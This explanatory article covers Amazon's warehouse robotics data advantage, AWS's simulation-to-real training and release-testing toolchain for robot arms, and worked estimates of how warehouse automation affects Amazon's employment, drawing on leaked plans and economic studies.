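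However, warehouse robots handle widely varied goods, even though their movements are repetitive. Amazon sells hundreds of millions of products, and rare problems such as a split bag or a leaking bottle occur in useful numbers only when robots handle billions of items. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 picks, a fleet that makes 5 million picks a day will record about 50 examples daily, while a laboratory that makes 1,000 a day will record one every three months or more, on average. More data should therefore keep improving how robots handle rare failures long after it has stopped improving ordinary picks, provided that the operator records and labels the failures.

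The premise about rivals is the weakest of the four. Generalist needed no fleet of a million robots, because it collected its data largely with "data hands", wearable pincers that record people doing manual work (*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*). GR00T 2 learned partly from 100,000 hours of first-person human video that NVIDIA has released openly, and *RoboJEPA* describes a model from Dyna Robotics that used a million hours of human and robot video. A robot maker without such resources can use a service that Physical Intelligence opened in October 2026, which lets developers upload their own data, adapt the company's latest model and run it on their robots (Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026)).

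These companies mostly lack robots at work. Data from a person wearing pincers does not show a suction cup losing its seal, or a machine starting to drift after running for 2,000 hours. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist whose argument Domae and colleagues summarise, thinks that useful robot data will accumulate only once conventional engineering and learning together make robots reliable enough to use. Amazon has already paid for that engineering. By contrast, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that Physical Intelligence was in talks in October at a valuation of about $20 billion while it had no revenue. Investors evidently believe that a company can get ahead without its own fleet, but Physical Intelligence has yet to show that customers will pay for the result.

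Amazon therefore has a lead, but only in warehouse robot arms that handle the kinds of goods it stocks. The lead comes more from having places where robots work every day than from records of what they did before. Other companies with many working robots could build a similar lead.

Under its agreement with Amazon, the German company NEURA Robotics plans to connect its training centres, where robots practise tasks under controlled conditions, to AWS's model-training service. If Amazon later tries NEURA's robots in its fulfilment centres, the work would supply "real-world data and use cases", according to the announcement carried by RoboticsTomorrow. NEURA could then record its own robots in a busy warehouse, which is what the maker of a new robot design needs most. The trial would also give an outside company some of the experience that is supposed to set Amazon apart, so ownership of the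 records, which the announcement does not specify, would be important.

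## Training in simulation and testing before release

The maker of a new robot has few records of it at work, and collecting them on real arms is slow and wears out the machines. Many developers therefore begin in a simulator, a program that calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it would move. Łysoń points out that a simulated arm can drop an item a million times without breaking anything. The first three parts of AWS's toolchain, which cover synthetic data, training and testing, rely heavily on simulation. The other two put the finished policy on the robot and improve it with data the robot collects at work.

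### One task in five steps

Suppose a developer wants an arm with two rubber-tipped fingers to take pouches of ground coffee out of a container and put them on a conveyor belt. (The figures for this task are illustrations.)

The developer first builds a virtual copy of the arm, the container and the pouches in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulator, and renders thousands of images with the pouches in different positions. The simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can outline each pouch and give its distance from the camera without human annotators. Nvidia's Cosmos models generate more images and training scenes. Some synthetic examples will be physically impossible, such as a pouch halfway through the container wall. AWS's *Sim-to-Real and Real-to-Sim* recommends filtering these out automatically before training.

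Training can use human demonstrations, simulated practice or both. The developer might start from GR00T, Nvidia's foundation model for robots, and adapt it to the coffee task on SageMaker, AWS's service for training models on rented computers. Isaac Lab, which Nvidia built on Isaac Sim, can train the policy in thousands of simulated copies of the task at once.

In the third step, validation, the developer runs the trained policy in simulated scenes that were not in its training, with fuller containers, poorer light or a new brand of pouch. A failure at this stage wastes only some computing time.

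In the fourth step, AWS IoT Greengrass installs the model on the robot's own computer and runs it there. It also collects sensor data while the robot works. In the fifth step, these data go to cloud storage and SageMaker retrains the model. If the arm keeps dropping half-empty pouches, the developer can add recordings of those failures to the training data and half-empty pouches to the simulator.

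AWS described most of this process in a design for customers in April 2026, six months before it released the toolchain. Le Fil Robotique reports that AWS closed RoboMaker, its earlier cloud platform for robot simulation, in 2025. That closure gives developers a reason to consider how hard it would be to leave the new toolchain. They would mainly have to replace the AWS services for training, storage and installation, because Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab are open source and also run on other computers.

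### Learning by trial and error

Simulated practice usually means reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and a program scores the results using a rule the developer writes, called the reward. For the coffee task, an attempt might earn 1 point if the pouch reaches the belt, lose 0.02 for every second it takes and lose 0.5 if the pouch bursts. A success in six seconds scores 0.88, and a failure after ten seconds scores −0.20.

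At first the policy acts almost at random. After each batch of attempts, the training program makes the actions from above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. In its simplest form, the change to the parameters is

Δ*θ* = *η* · (*R* − *b*) · ∇ log π(*a* | *o*)

Here *R* is the attempt's score, *b* is the average score of recent attempts and *η* sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction that moves the parameters to make action *a* more likely when the robot observes *o*. If the average is 0.40, the successful attempt has a weight of +0.48 and the failed one −0.60.

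Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it needs an enormous number of attempts. If 4,000 simulated arms each make one attempt every ten seconds, they make 1.44 million an hour. At that pace, one real arm would need 4,000 hours, or more than five months without a break. Simulators are also getting faster. Docca reports that the latest version of Isaac Lab trained up to 2.5 times as fast as an earlier one in a test of delicate handling guided by camera images.

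The policy learns whatever the reward favours, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Without the penalty for burst pouches, training would probably produce a very hard grip, because that is the surest way to avoid dropping anything. AWS says its users get the best results when they design the reward carefully and keep adjusting the simulator's physics to match a real prototype.

### Why simulated skills fail on real machines

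A policy that works in the simulator often does worse on the real robot. This loss of performance, called the simulation gap, arises because every simulator simplifies the physical world.

Friction is a good example. To hold a pouch still, each of the two fingers has to press with a force of at least

*F* = *mg* / (2*μ*)

where *mg* is the weight of the pouch and *μ* is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the fingers grip its surface. A 250-gram pouch weighs about 2.45 newtons. If the simulator sets *μ* at 0.5, a force of 2.45 newtons per finger is enough. If the real pouch is glossier and *μ* is 0.3, each finger needs 4.1 newtons, and a policy that presses with 3 will drop it.

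Training tends to make such errors worse. If the reward also penalizes squeezing, the policy will settle on a grip only slightly stronger than the simulator requires, which leaves no margin for a slippery pouch. AWS describes the general problem as a model that "learns to exploit the perfection of the simulation".

Motors also cause errors because they respond with a delay, their gears have some play, and their behaviour changes as they warm up. If a real arm moves at half a metre per second and reacts 40 milliseconds later than its simulated copy, its fingers will be 2 centimetres from where they would be in simulation. Cameras add noise and distortion, and a lamp's reflection can hide the edge of a foil pouch.

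Soft items are harder to simulate than rigid ones because they change shape when gripped. When a robot picks up a pouch of coffee, the coffee shifts, the sides give way and the fingers may end up holding an empty corner. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes software that simulates cloth and soft bodies together with rigid ones, and the latest version can also use Newton, an open-source physics program that handles cables and cloth. These tools help only if the developer enters realistic values for the pouch's stiffness and how easily its contents move.

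### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's settings during training. For each attempt, the developer draws new values for friction, weight, motor delay and lighting. The policy then has to learn movements that work across the whole range, and the real pouch will probably fall within it. AWS stresses that the range of conditions matters more than the number of examples.

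Training across a wide range of friction can, however, make a policy grip too hard. If the coefficient of friction can be as low as 0.2, a policy that doesn't measure slip has to press with 6.1 newtons to hold every pouch, two and a half times the force needed at 0.5. That could burst a thin pouch. If the fingers have force sensors, the policy can avoid this by starting gently and tightening its grip when the pouch begins to slide.

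The developer can also fit the simulator to real measurements. An object that starts sliding at speed *v* on a level surface stops after a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*), where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the developer slides a pouch at half a metre per second across a sheet of the rubber used on the fingers, and it stops after 4.2 centimetres, *μ* is about 0.30. With *μ* set at 0.5, the simulated pouch would have stopped after 2.5 centimetres. For a whole robot, engineers replay recorded movements in the simulator and adjust many settings together until the simulated movements match the recorded ones. MicroAGI, which trains an arm to swap Ethernet cables, has automated building and calibrating its simulations, according to Docca.

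Measurements go out of date as rubber wears and suppliers change their packaging. They can also mislead, because a motor that responds late and a slippery surface may make the arm miss in the same way. A sensible approach is to measure each setting, then vary it within a narrow range around the measured value. Developers can also turn camera footage or laser scans of a real workstation into a virtual one.

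The third remedy is to mix in real data. Suppose a developer has 100,000 simulated recordings and 500 real ones. If training samples every recording equally often, real recordings make up only 0.5% of the examples and have little influence. If half the examples in each batch are real, each real recording appears 200 times as often as each simulated one. The model may then memorise those 500 recordings, including the particular table and lighting in them.

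An industrial example from AWS combines the three methods. In simulation, an arm learns to insert gears while the program varies the friction, the insertion angle and the fit between the parts. Tests on the real arm may then show that friction is higher or that the parts vary more than in the simulator. Engineers use the sensor data to retrain the model and correct the simulator, so that the next policy trains with more accurate physics.

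### How large is the gap?

To measure the gap, engineers have to run the same policy on the real robot and in the simulator, with matching items and starting positions, and compare the success rates. AWS explains the gap's causes at length but gives no such measurement for its toolchain.

Experiments by Amazon and AWS provide only partial evidence of how well training in simulation transfers to real robots. Park and colleagues compared their simulation-trained policies for Vulcan with the hand-written method on a real robot, but did not compare the policies' real and simulated results. AWS and Telexistence tested transfer in the opposite direction, and their model, trained on real recordings, failed in the simulator. AWS and Config got a large gain from changing the lighting and surfaces in recordings, which suggests that appearance accounts for much of a robot's trouble in a new setting,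 but they did not test friction or motor delay.

A simulator can be useful even if its success rates are too high, as long as it ranks policies correctly. Suppose policy A succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 88% on the real arm, while policy B succeeds 92% and 85% of the time, respectively. The developer would choose A based on either set of results. But the simulator would lead the developer to the wrong choice if policy C reached 97% in simulation by relying on unrealistically good friction and only 80% on the real arm. Developers can check for this by testing several policies on a real arm and comparing the two rankings before they use the simulator to choose among hundreds.

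### What runs on the robot and what runs in the cloud

In a December briefing, Sri Elaprolu of AWS told reporters that whether a task should run in the cloud or on the robot depends on how quickly it needs a response, according to 智东西's article on 凤凰网. Training and simulation can happen in the cloud, where a company rents many computers for a short time. Motion control and emergency stops should stay on the robot as far as possible. Vulcan's stowing arm, for instance, updates its commands 500 times a second. If a reply from a distant data centre took 50 milliseconds, the arm would need 25 updates while it waited. A robot that depends on the cloud also stops working when the connection fails.

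SiliconANGLE describes a third tier between the two, made up of on-site computers that can serve many robots with less delay than the cloud. They would suit work such as coordinating traffic within one building. Tasks that can wait longer can go to the cloud, as do the checks that decide whether Vulcan should attempt an item.

A model that runs on a robot has to fit in the robot's memory and respond in time. The version of GR00T in one of AWS's guides has 3 billion parameters. If each takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, the parameters alone need 6 gigabytes. Engineers can reduce this by quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. At 8 bits each, the parameters need 3 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they need 1.5 gigabytes.

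Quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest of a limited set of values. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow steps of about 0.008, so 0.3712 becomes about 0.370. With 4 bits, the steps are about 0.14, so the same parameter becomes 0.43. A single error of that size may not matter, but billions can change the robot's movements.

The alternative is distillation, in which engineers train a smaller model to match the large model's outputs. They can therefore use any camera images they have, labeled or not. But the smaller model has less capacity, and its performance may drop first on rare cases, since they contribute little to the average error.

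Elaprolu said developers shrink the model after they have tested it thoroughly. The robot then runs a different model from the one that passed, so developers need to repeat the tests with the smaller model on the robot's own computer, where a slow response can make a correct movement come too late.

### How many picks a release test needs

Success rates vary by chance, so a short test can easily favour the worse version. To compare two versions with true success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of picks needed for each is about

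*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning the test would wrongly find a difference between two equally good versions 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

Amazon's learned ranking for Robin succeeded in 93.73% of picks and its best hand-written rule in 92.28%. Detecting this difference requires about 4,850 picks with each method. An arm that makes 300 picks an hour would need about 16 hours to test each one.

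Smaller improvements take longer to confirm, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of picks needed. To detect an improvement from 93.63% to 93.73%, engineers need about 930,000 picks per version. One arm would need more than four months for each version, whereas the Robin arms together can make enough picks to test both in about nine hours on a busy day. Even if none of the data go into training, a large fleet lets Amazon find and keep many improvements that are too small for a company with a few arms to measure.

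The formula assumes that picks are independent, but they rarely are, because picks by one arm within the same hour share the same worn suction cups and similar packages. If engineers collect picks in groups of 50 and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of only 0.02, they need about twice as many picks as the formula gives. They should also assign the versions at random, as Hudson and colleagues did with Vulcan's two planners, so that one version doesn't get the easier goods. And they should fix the length of the test beforehand, because stopping as soon as the new version is ahead makes it more likely to win by luck.

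Harmful events need a different calculation because a good robot may produce none during the test. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful event in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the upper limit of the rate at 95% confidence. After 4,850 picks without a burst pouch, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,600, or one burst pouch every five or six hours at 300 picks an hour.

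To show that an event happens less than once in a million picks, engineers need 3 million picks without one. Simulated picks can't replace real ones, because the event may be caused by something the simulator leaves out. Running enough trials to show that injuries to people are rare would be unacceptable in any case, so developers have to limit the robot's speed and force with separate safety controls that keep working whatever the policy does.

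### Releasing in stages

No company can make 3 million picks with a new version before releasing it anywhere, so the release has to be part of the test. AWS advises customers to begin real-world testing in controlled environments before full production. A developer can start by running the new version on live camera images while the old one controls the arm. This reveals crashes, slow responses and strange choices, but when the new version chooses a different pick, the developer can't tell whether the grip would have held.

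After that, the developer can give the new version to more arms at each stage. In this example, each arm makes 300 picks an hour for 20 hours a day:

| Stage | Picks | Upper limit on the rate of harmful events if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 arm for 2 days | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10 arms for 3 days | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 100 arms for 7 days | 4.2 million | 1 in 1.4 million |

If the new version bursts one pouch in 10,000, the first stage has about a 30% chance of missing the problem. The second would produce about 18 burst pouches, enough to notice while only ten arms run the new version.

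The developer also needs a way to return to the old version, known as a rollback, and should decide in advance when to use it. If 6.27% of picks normally fail, chance alone will rarely push the failure rate above 8.6% in any given 1,000 picks, so a higher rate could trigger a rollback automatically. AWS's April design keeps trained models in versioned storage, so the developer can retrieve an old one. It also retrains the model when performance falls, but retraining takes time, so a rollback is the better first response if a new release caused the fall.

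Rolling back an update doesn't help if the robots are doing worse because conditions have changed, such as when a supplier switches to glossier foil. To check for this, the developer can leave some arms on the old version throughout the release. If both groups get worse, the update is probably not the cause. A rollback can also fail if the update came with new fingers or a different camera position, because the old policy no longer fits the machine. Developers should therefore change hardware and software separately where they can.

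### Better on average, worse for pouches

An update can raise the overall success rate and still do harm. Suppose the arm now handles boxes too, and they make up 90% of its picks:

| | Share of picks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 90% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Pouches | 10% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| All items | 100% | 93.2% | 94.4% |

In every 100,000 picks, the new version fails with 1,800 fewer boxes and 600 more pouches, so it would pass a test of the overall failure rate. But if retrying a box takes 10 seconds and cleaning up after a failed pouch takes a worker a minute, the update saves 5 hours of retries and adds 10 hours of cleaning. Amazon's 2025 method for improving Robin's picks had a similar trade-off, reducing missed packages but slightly increasing how often the robot lifted several at once.

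Developers can find such problems only if they test each class of item separately, which takes more picks. Detecting the fall from 86% to 80% takes about 610 pouches per version, which means 6,100 picks if pouches are a tenth of the goods, or 61,000 if they are a hundredth. Testing many classes also produces false alarms. If 20 classes have not changed, one on average will still appear to differ at the 5% significance level, so developers should use a stricter threshold or repeat the test for any class that looks worse.

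The developer in this example could still use the update for boxes and keep the old version for pouches, if the arm's camera distinguishes them reliably and its computer has room for both models. Sending all pouches to a worker would also protect the goods, but the arm would lose a tenth of its work.

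## Estimating the effect on the number of jobs

Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, could not predict whether robots would eventually replace jobs there, including his own. "Who knows?" he said, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (28 October 2026). The remark came from Business Insider's visit to the warehouse, which was unrelated to AWS's launch of the toolchain earlier that month.

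Robots and jobs have both increased in the building where Khan works. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish account of the visit, describes a warehouse of about 130,000 square metres with hundreds of robots that transport goods, sort packages and move carts. The warehouse employs more than 3,000 people, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023, and Amazon attributes the increase to demand. But Khan also said that one Robin arm does about the work of two to seven people who used to sort packages by hand.

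Both facts can be true because the number of jobs depends on how much a warehouse ships and how much work each item takes. Nobody knows how either will change over ten years, but we can work out what would have to happen for jobs to grow or shrink.

### Volume times labour per item

The number of jobs in a warehouse is

*J* = *V* · *h* / *H*

where *V* is the number of items it ships in a year, *h* is the hours of work per item and *H* is the hours one employee works in a year. A warehouse that ships 100 million items at 0.03 hours each (108 seconds) needs 3 million hours of work. If employees work 1,500 hours a year, that makes 2,000 jobs. If the company switches to shorter shifts and the average falls to 1,200 hours, it needs 2,500 people for the same work, so a rise in headcount doesn't always mean more work for people.

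With hours per employee constant, only volume and labour per item matter. The table shows the number of jobs for every 100 that exist now:

| Change in volume | Labour per item falls 20% | Falls 40% | Falls 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Up 25% | 100 | 75 | 62.5 |
| Up 50% | 120 | 90 | 75 |
| Doubles | 160 | 120 | 100 |

If volume doubles, the number of jobs stays the same when labour per item halves, and rises by 20% when labour per item falls by 40%. Volume that doubles in eight years grows by about 9% a year, and labour per item has to fall by about 8.3% a year to cancel that out. If labour per item falls faster than this, the company will need fewer people even though its sales are growing.

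The growth at Tracy fits this arithmetic. Stenlund reports that Amazon's newer, more automated fulfilment centres are about 25% more productive. If that means 25% more items per hour of work, each item takes 20% less labour. If this applies to Tracy, an older type of warehouse would need about 3,750 people to do the work that 3,000 do there. Tracy would then have added 2,000 jobs since it opened, and automation would have prevented another 750. A new warehouse also normally hires as it fills up, so some of the growth would have happened without robots.

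Estimates that start from the number of robots are much less useful. Khan's figure of two to seven workers per robot applies only to Robin, a robotic arm, and most of Amazon's million robots are not arms. Applying the figure to all of them would give two to seven million jobs replaced, which is more than Amazon's entire workforce. Even for Robin the range is wide, since a thousand of the arms would do the work of 2,000 to 7,000 sorters.

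A robot also affects only some of the work that an item needs. If sorting takes 10% of the labour per item and robot arms remove four-fifths of that, total labour per item falls by 8%. At Tracy, people still load the lorries, because packages have to be fitted together to use the space well, and they deal with damaged or mislabelled goods. Amazon is looking into automating the loading too. *h* must also include the work that people take over when a robot fails. In Vulcan's trial in early 2025, more than a quarter of assigned requests were left to people.

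### Layoffs, unfilled vacancies and avoided hiring

A company can end up employing fewer people than it otherwise would in three ways. It can lay off workers, not replace workers who leave, or avoid hiring by automating the additional work as it grows. Nobody loses a job in the last two cases, but people looking for work find fewer openings.

Warehouses can shrink quickly without layoffs because so many workers leave. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, recalls that some teams at Amazon once warned that the company might run out of people to hire, partly because warehouse workers quit or lost their jobs so fast. If 5% of a warehouse's staff left each month and the company replaced none of them, the warehouse would lose a quarter of its staff in under six months. A lack of layoffs at a warehouse is therefore weak evidence that automation has had no effect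 on jobs there.

Amazon's large layoffs have been in its offices. In October 2025 it cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs, about 4% of its corporate workforce. The company said the cuts would reduce bureaucracy and move resources to its biggest bets. Many people took them as a sign that AI was replacing office workers, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had written that June that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce. Del Rey thinks attributing the cuts mostly to AI is probably an oversimplification. If AI did cause any of these losses, it was software for office work, so an estimate of warehouse robots' effect on jobs shouldn't include them.

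### What the leaked plans describe

The best-known figures on Amazon's robots and jobs are projections of avoided hiring. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents and interviews with people at the company. The documents projected that robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States whom it would otherwise need by 2027, and save about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*). The number of avoided hires would exceed 600,000 by 2033, while the company aimed to sell twice as many products (heise online, *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots*).

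The technology news site GeekWire quoted the robotics team as saying that automation would "flatten Amazon's hiring curve over the next 10 years". A flat curve means that the workforce stops growing. Both headlines use the word "replace", which suggests instead that people now working at Amazon will lose their jobs.

The number of people Amazon would employ under this plan depends on how many it expected to need without the new robots, which the published accounts don't give. Amazon had almost 1.2 million employees in the United States in 2025. For a rough calculation, suppose that all of them do work that grows with sales. If sales double and nothing else changes, the company needs 2.4 million people. Avoiding 600,000 hires would leave it with 1.8 million, 50% more than in 2025. If the workforce is to stay at 1.2 million, the planners must have expected to need only 1.8 million without the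 new robots, because other improvements would cut labour per item by 25%. Avoiding 600,000 hires is therefore compatible with either a much larger workforce or no growth at all. The phrase about a flat hiring curve makes no growth more likely.

The 160,000 hires Amazon would avoid by 2027 equal about 13% of its American workforce at the time of the leak. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, had estimated that Amazon's robotic warehouses would save it $2 billion to $4 billion a year by 2027. Its analysts used the leaked figure to raise that estimate to as much as $10 billion a year. Dividing $10 billion by 160,000 gives $62,500 per avoided job, a plausible annual cost for a full-time warehouse worker with benefits. The analysts also found that the reported plan to build about 40 new robotic warehouses by 2027 matched their own forecast. These comparisons show that the leaked numbers are reasonable,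 but they aren't independent evidence that Amazon will reach them, because the higher savings estimate is based on the leak.

The documents also set a goal of automating 75% of Amazon's operations. Church reports in *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout* that a robot helped at some point with 75% of the items delivered in 2024, a figure easily confused with that goal. A robot that carries a shelf to a worker has helped with the item, though the worker still picks it by hand. Neither figure means that 75% of the jobs will disappear.

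The most concrete numbers are for Amazon's fulfilment centre in Shreveport, Louisiana, which uses about 1,000 robots. According to the documents, the centre is a model for later ones, and Amazon employed about 25% fewer people there in 2024 than it would have without the new systems. With more robots in 2026, the company expected to need roughly half as many people as it would with older methods for a similar volume.

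Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, used the same warehouse as an example of robots creating work. He said it had added about 2,500 roles that didn't exist before, and was "not a net job killer". His account is compatible with the documents, because he compares the building with an empty site, while the comparison in the documents is with a less automated building. If 2,500 people work there after a 25% reduction, the older methods would have required about 3,300, so automation avoided about 800 hires. The comparison with a less automated building is the right one for estimating how robots affect jobs, since Amazon could have opened a warehouse in Shreveport without the robots. But the 25% figure comes from an internal estimate of staffing in a building that Amazon never built.

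### Project Tetromino

Delivery stations are the last stop before packages go out to customers. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes them as still mostly manual. Workers often sort packages by hand, load them into bags and set them out for the drivers.

In August 2026 Business Insider reported on a leaked Amazon plan for "fully automated" delivery stations, called Project Tetromino. Amazon might spend $103 million on a pilot site in 2028, then build five more in 2029 and ten in 2030. Part of the technology could come from Boxbot, a Californian company whose conveyors and storage trays put packages into the right order for loading. Boxbot advertises its process as up to ten times faster than manual methods. According to the leaked plan, whole stations would process packages 2.5 times faster than now.

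The number of jobs lost can't be calculated from speed alone. If a station handles 2.5 times as many packages with the same staff, labour per package falls by 60%. If it also needs only half the staff, labour per package falls by 80%. The number of jobs then depends on whether Amazon uses the extra capacity to deliver more packages or to close other stations. Either way, sixteen sites would hardly change the total by 2030. If each needed 200 fewer people, Amazon would lose 3,200 jobs out of more than 1.5 million. The effect on jobs would be much larger if the pilot worked and Amazon then rebuilt its other stations.

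Amazon disputed the report. Its spokesman Brad Glasser told GeekWire that the details were "inaccurate and don't reflect our current plans", and that the company regularly evaluates many such early concepts. His statement is a reason to treat the dates and sums as provisional, although he didn't deny that Amazon was considering the idea. Amazon does change its plans for robots, as it did when it quickly withdrew Blue Jay.

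### What Amazon has answered

Amazon told The New York Times that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. A spokesperson said they reflected the view of a single team. The caution is fair, because a robotics team asking for money has reason to be optimistic about robots. But Amazon hasn't published a company-wide forecast.

Brady's answers have varied. At a conference in London in 2025, Del Rey asked him whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as Vulcan took on more work. Brady said it could have "a thousand or more", and when pressed, "Not less." That October, the day after The New York Times published its report, he told reporters it was impossible to predict what would happen in ten years. He then asked Church, "How can I guarantee that I know what's going to happen in the future?" His later answers are more defensible and close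 to Khan's.

Ofori Agboka, a vice president who leads Amazon's human resources work, gave the most recent answer in an interview in November 2026. Koetsier (2026) summarises the interview in *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, writing that automation might reduce the company's future hiring needs, but that Amazon's leaders emphasise that people will always be crucial. If this summary is accurate, Amazon now accepts that automation may let it avoid some hiring, and mainly disputes how much. The claim that people will always be needed doesn't help with the estimate, since it would be true of a warehouse with 3,000 employees or with 300.

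Brady bases his argument for "not less" on what he calls a flywheel, in which robots let a warehouse process more orders, and more orders mean more unusual cases for people to handle and more machines for them to maintain. He told Church that robots also let Amazon store perhaps 40% more goods in one building, so customers find more to buy and receive it sooner. But if labour per item halves, as projected for Shreveport in the leaked documents, a warehouse with 1,000 employees has to ship twice as much to keep them all, and would need only 700 if it shipped 40% more.

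Lower prices alone are unlikely to bring in enough orders. If an item sells for $20, an assumed price, and Amazon passes on the whole saving of 30 cents, the price falls by 1.5%. If automation has reduced labour per item by 20%, volume has to rise by 25% to keep jobs level, so each 1% off the price would have to raise sales by about 17%. Shoppers would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to price. Brady's flywheel therefore relies on faster delivery, a wider range and the general growth of online shopping. Some of that growth would have come without the new robots, and the jobs it creates shouldn't be counted as an effect of the robots.

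### Employees and robots since 2014

Amazon's history gives some support to both sides. In 2014, a different Amazon warehouse in Tracy had 3,000 Kiva robots. They had cut the time to process some orders from well over an hour to as little as 13 minutes, and the building could hold 50% more stock because people no longer needed wide aisles. Amazon's workforce grew about tenfold over the next seven years, although the prediction in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014) was reasonable at the time.

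The table combines the year-end headcounts in Amazon's annual reports with the robot counts that Fortune (2019) and Amazon gave around the same time. The last row uses figures journalists reported in October 2026. Wilkins gave the headcount as over 1.5 million, and Spider's Web gave it as 1.6 million.

| Year | Employees worldwide | Robots | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 154,000 | 15,000 | about 10 |
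| 2019 | 798,000 | over 200,000 | about 4 |
| 2024 | 1.56 million | over 750,000 | about 2 |
| 2026 | 1.5–1.6 million | over 1 million | about 1.5 |

Between 2014 and 2019 Amazon added more than 640,000 employees and about 185,000 robots, so robots didn't prevent rapid hiring. But the workforce reached about 1.6 million at the end of 2021 and hasn't grown since, while the number of robots has risen by hundreds of thousands. This looks like the flat hiring curve in the leaked documents, and robots may well be part of the cause. Another cause is that Amazon expanded very fast during the pandemic and afterwards had more staff and space than it needed.

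The totals are also a poor measure of warehouse work. They include programmers, office staff and the employees of Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon bought in 2017, but leave out most of the drivers who deliver Amazon's packages, because they work for contractors. A change in the number of these other employees can hide a change in the number of warehouse workers. The ratio of employees to robots means little by itself, since the robots do such different kinds of work.

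Del Rey cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that comes closer to the question. The average Amazon facility employed fewer people in 2025 than at any time in the previous 16 years. Automation could be the reason, but as he points out, Amazon has also opened many small delivery facilities, which lower the average. Suppose a company has ten warehouses with 2,000 workers each and ten delivery stations with 200 each, an average of 1,100. If it opens another twenty stations of the same size, the average falls to 650, even though the company has added 4,000 jobs and cut none. The analysis would be better evidence of the effect of robots if it compared large warehouses only with each other.

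### What economists have measured

Economists can't observe how a place or firm would have fared without robots, so they compare it with similar ones that had fewer. The best-known study for the United States is *Robots and Jobs* (2020) by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. Over the period from 1990 to 2007, they compared zones that had many jobs in industries installing robots, such as car making, with zones that had few. To avoid confusing the effect of robots with other troubles in American industry, they predicted each zone's exposure from how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe.

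One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. This is a loss of about 3.3 jobs per robot across the country. The loss was larger in the zone that received the robot, at about six jobs, because other places shared the benefit of cheaper goods.

The study counted industrial robots, mostly arms that weld, paint or assemble, and not small vehicles that carry shelves. Its data also end before Amazon bought its first warehouse robot. Multiplying 3.3 by Amazon's million robots would therefore be a mistake. But the study does establish that robots can reduce employment across a whole local economy, even after people have had time to find other work.

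Germany had a different result, however. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues applied a similar design to German administrative records and found that robots reduced employment in manufacturing, but new jobs in services made up for the loss. Workers already employed in the affected firms tended to keep their jobs and take on new tasks, and most of the harm fell on young people entering the labour market. One would expect this pattern if firms hired fewer people instead of laying workers off, and a count of layoffs would have missed it. German labour law and training differ from those in the United States, so Amazon's workers in California can't count on the same outcome.

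Studies of individual firms often find that companies with robots hire more people. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20–25% within four years and their employment by about 10% on average, while firms that did not adopt them lost a substantial number of jobs. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found a similar pattern in France. Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturing firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but they accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. These firms grew, but their competitors shrank by more. A 20-percentage-point increase in robot adoption across an industry was associated with 3.2% lower industry employment.

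A firm that adopts robots can take customers from its rivals, so its own employment can rise while total employment falls. Suppose two retailers each ship 100 million items a year and need 10 workers per million items, so each employs 1,000 people. The first installs robots, then needs only 8 workers per million items, and takes 40 million items a year of business from the second by delivering faster. The first now employs 1,120 people and can truthfully say it has added jobs since installing robots, but the second employs only 600. Together they ship as many items as before with 280 fewer workers.

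| | Items before | Jobs before | Items after | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with robots | 100 million | 1,000 | 140 million | 1,120 |
| Retailer without robots | 100 million | 1,000 | 60 million | 600 |
| Both | 200 million | 2,000 | 200 million | 1,720 |

The result would be better for workers if the additional orders were new purchases rather than ones taken from a rival. People who save money on deliveries may also spend it on things that other workers make, and somebody has to build and repair the robots. Amazon's own headcount doesn't measure these effects. Brady's remark that no company created more American jobs in the previous decade may be correct, but it doesn't account for the shops and smaller online sellers that lost business to Amazon, whether or not robots contributed.

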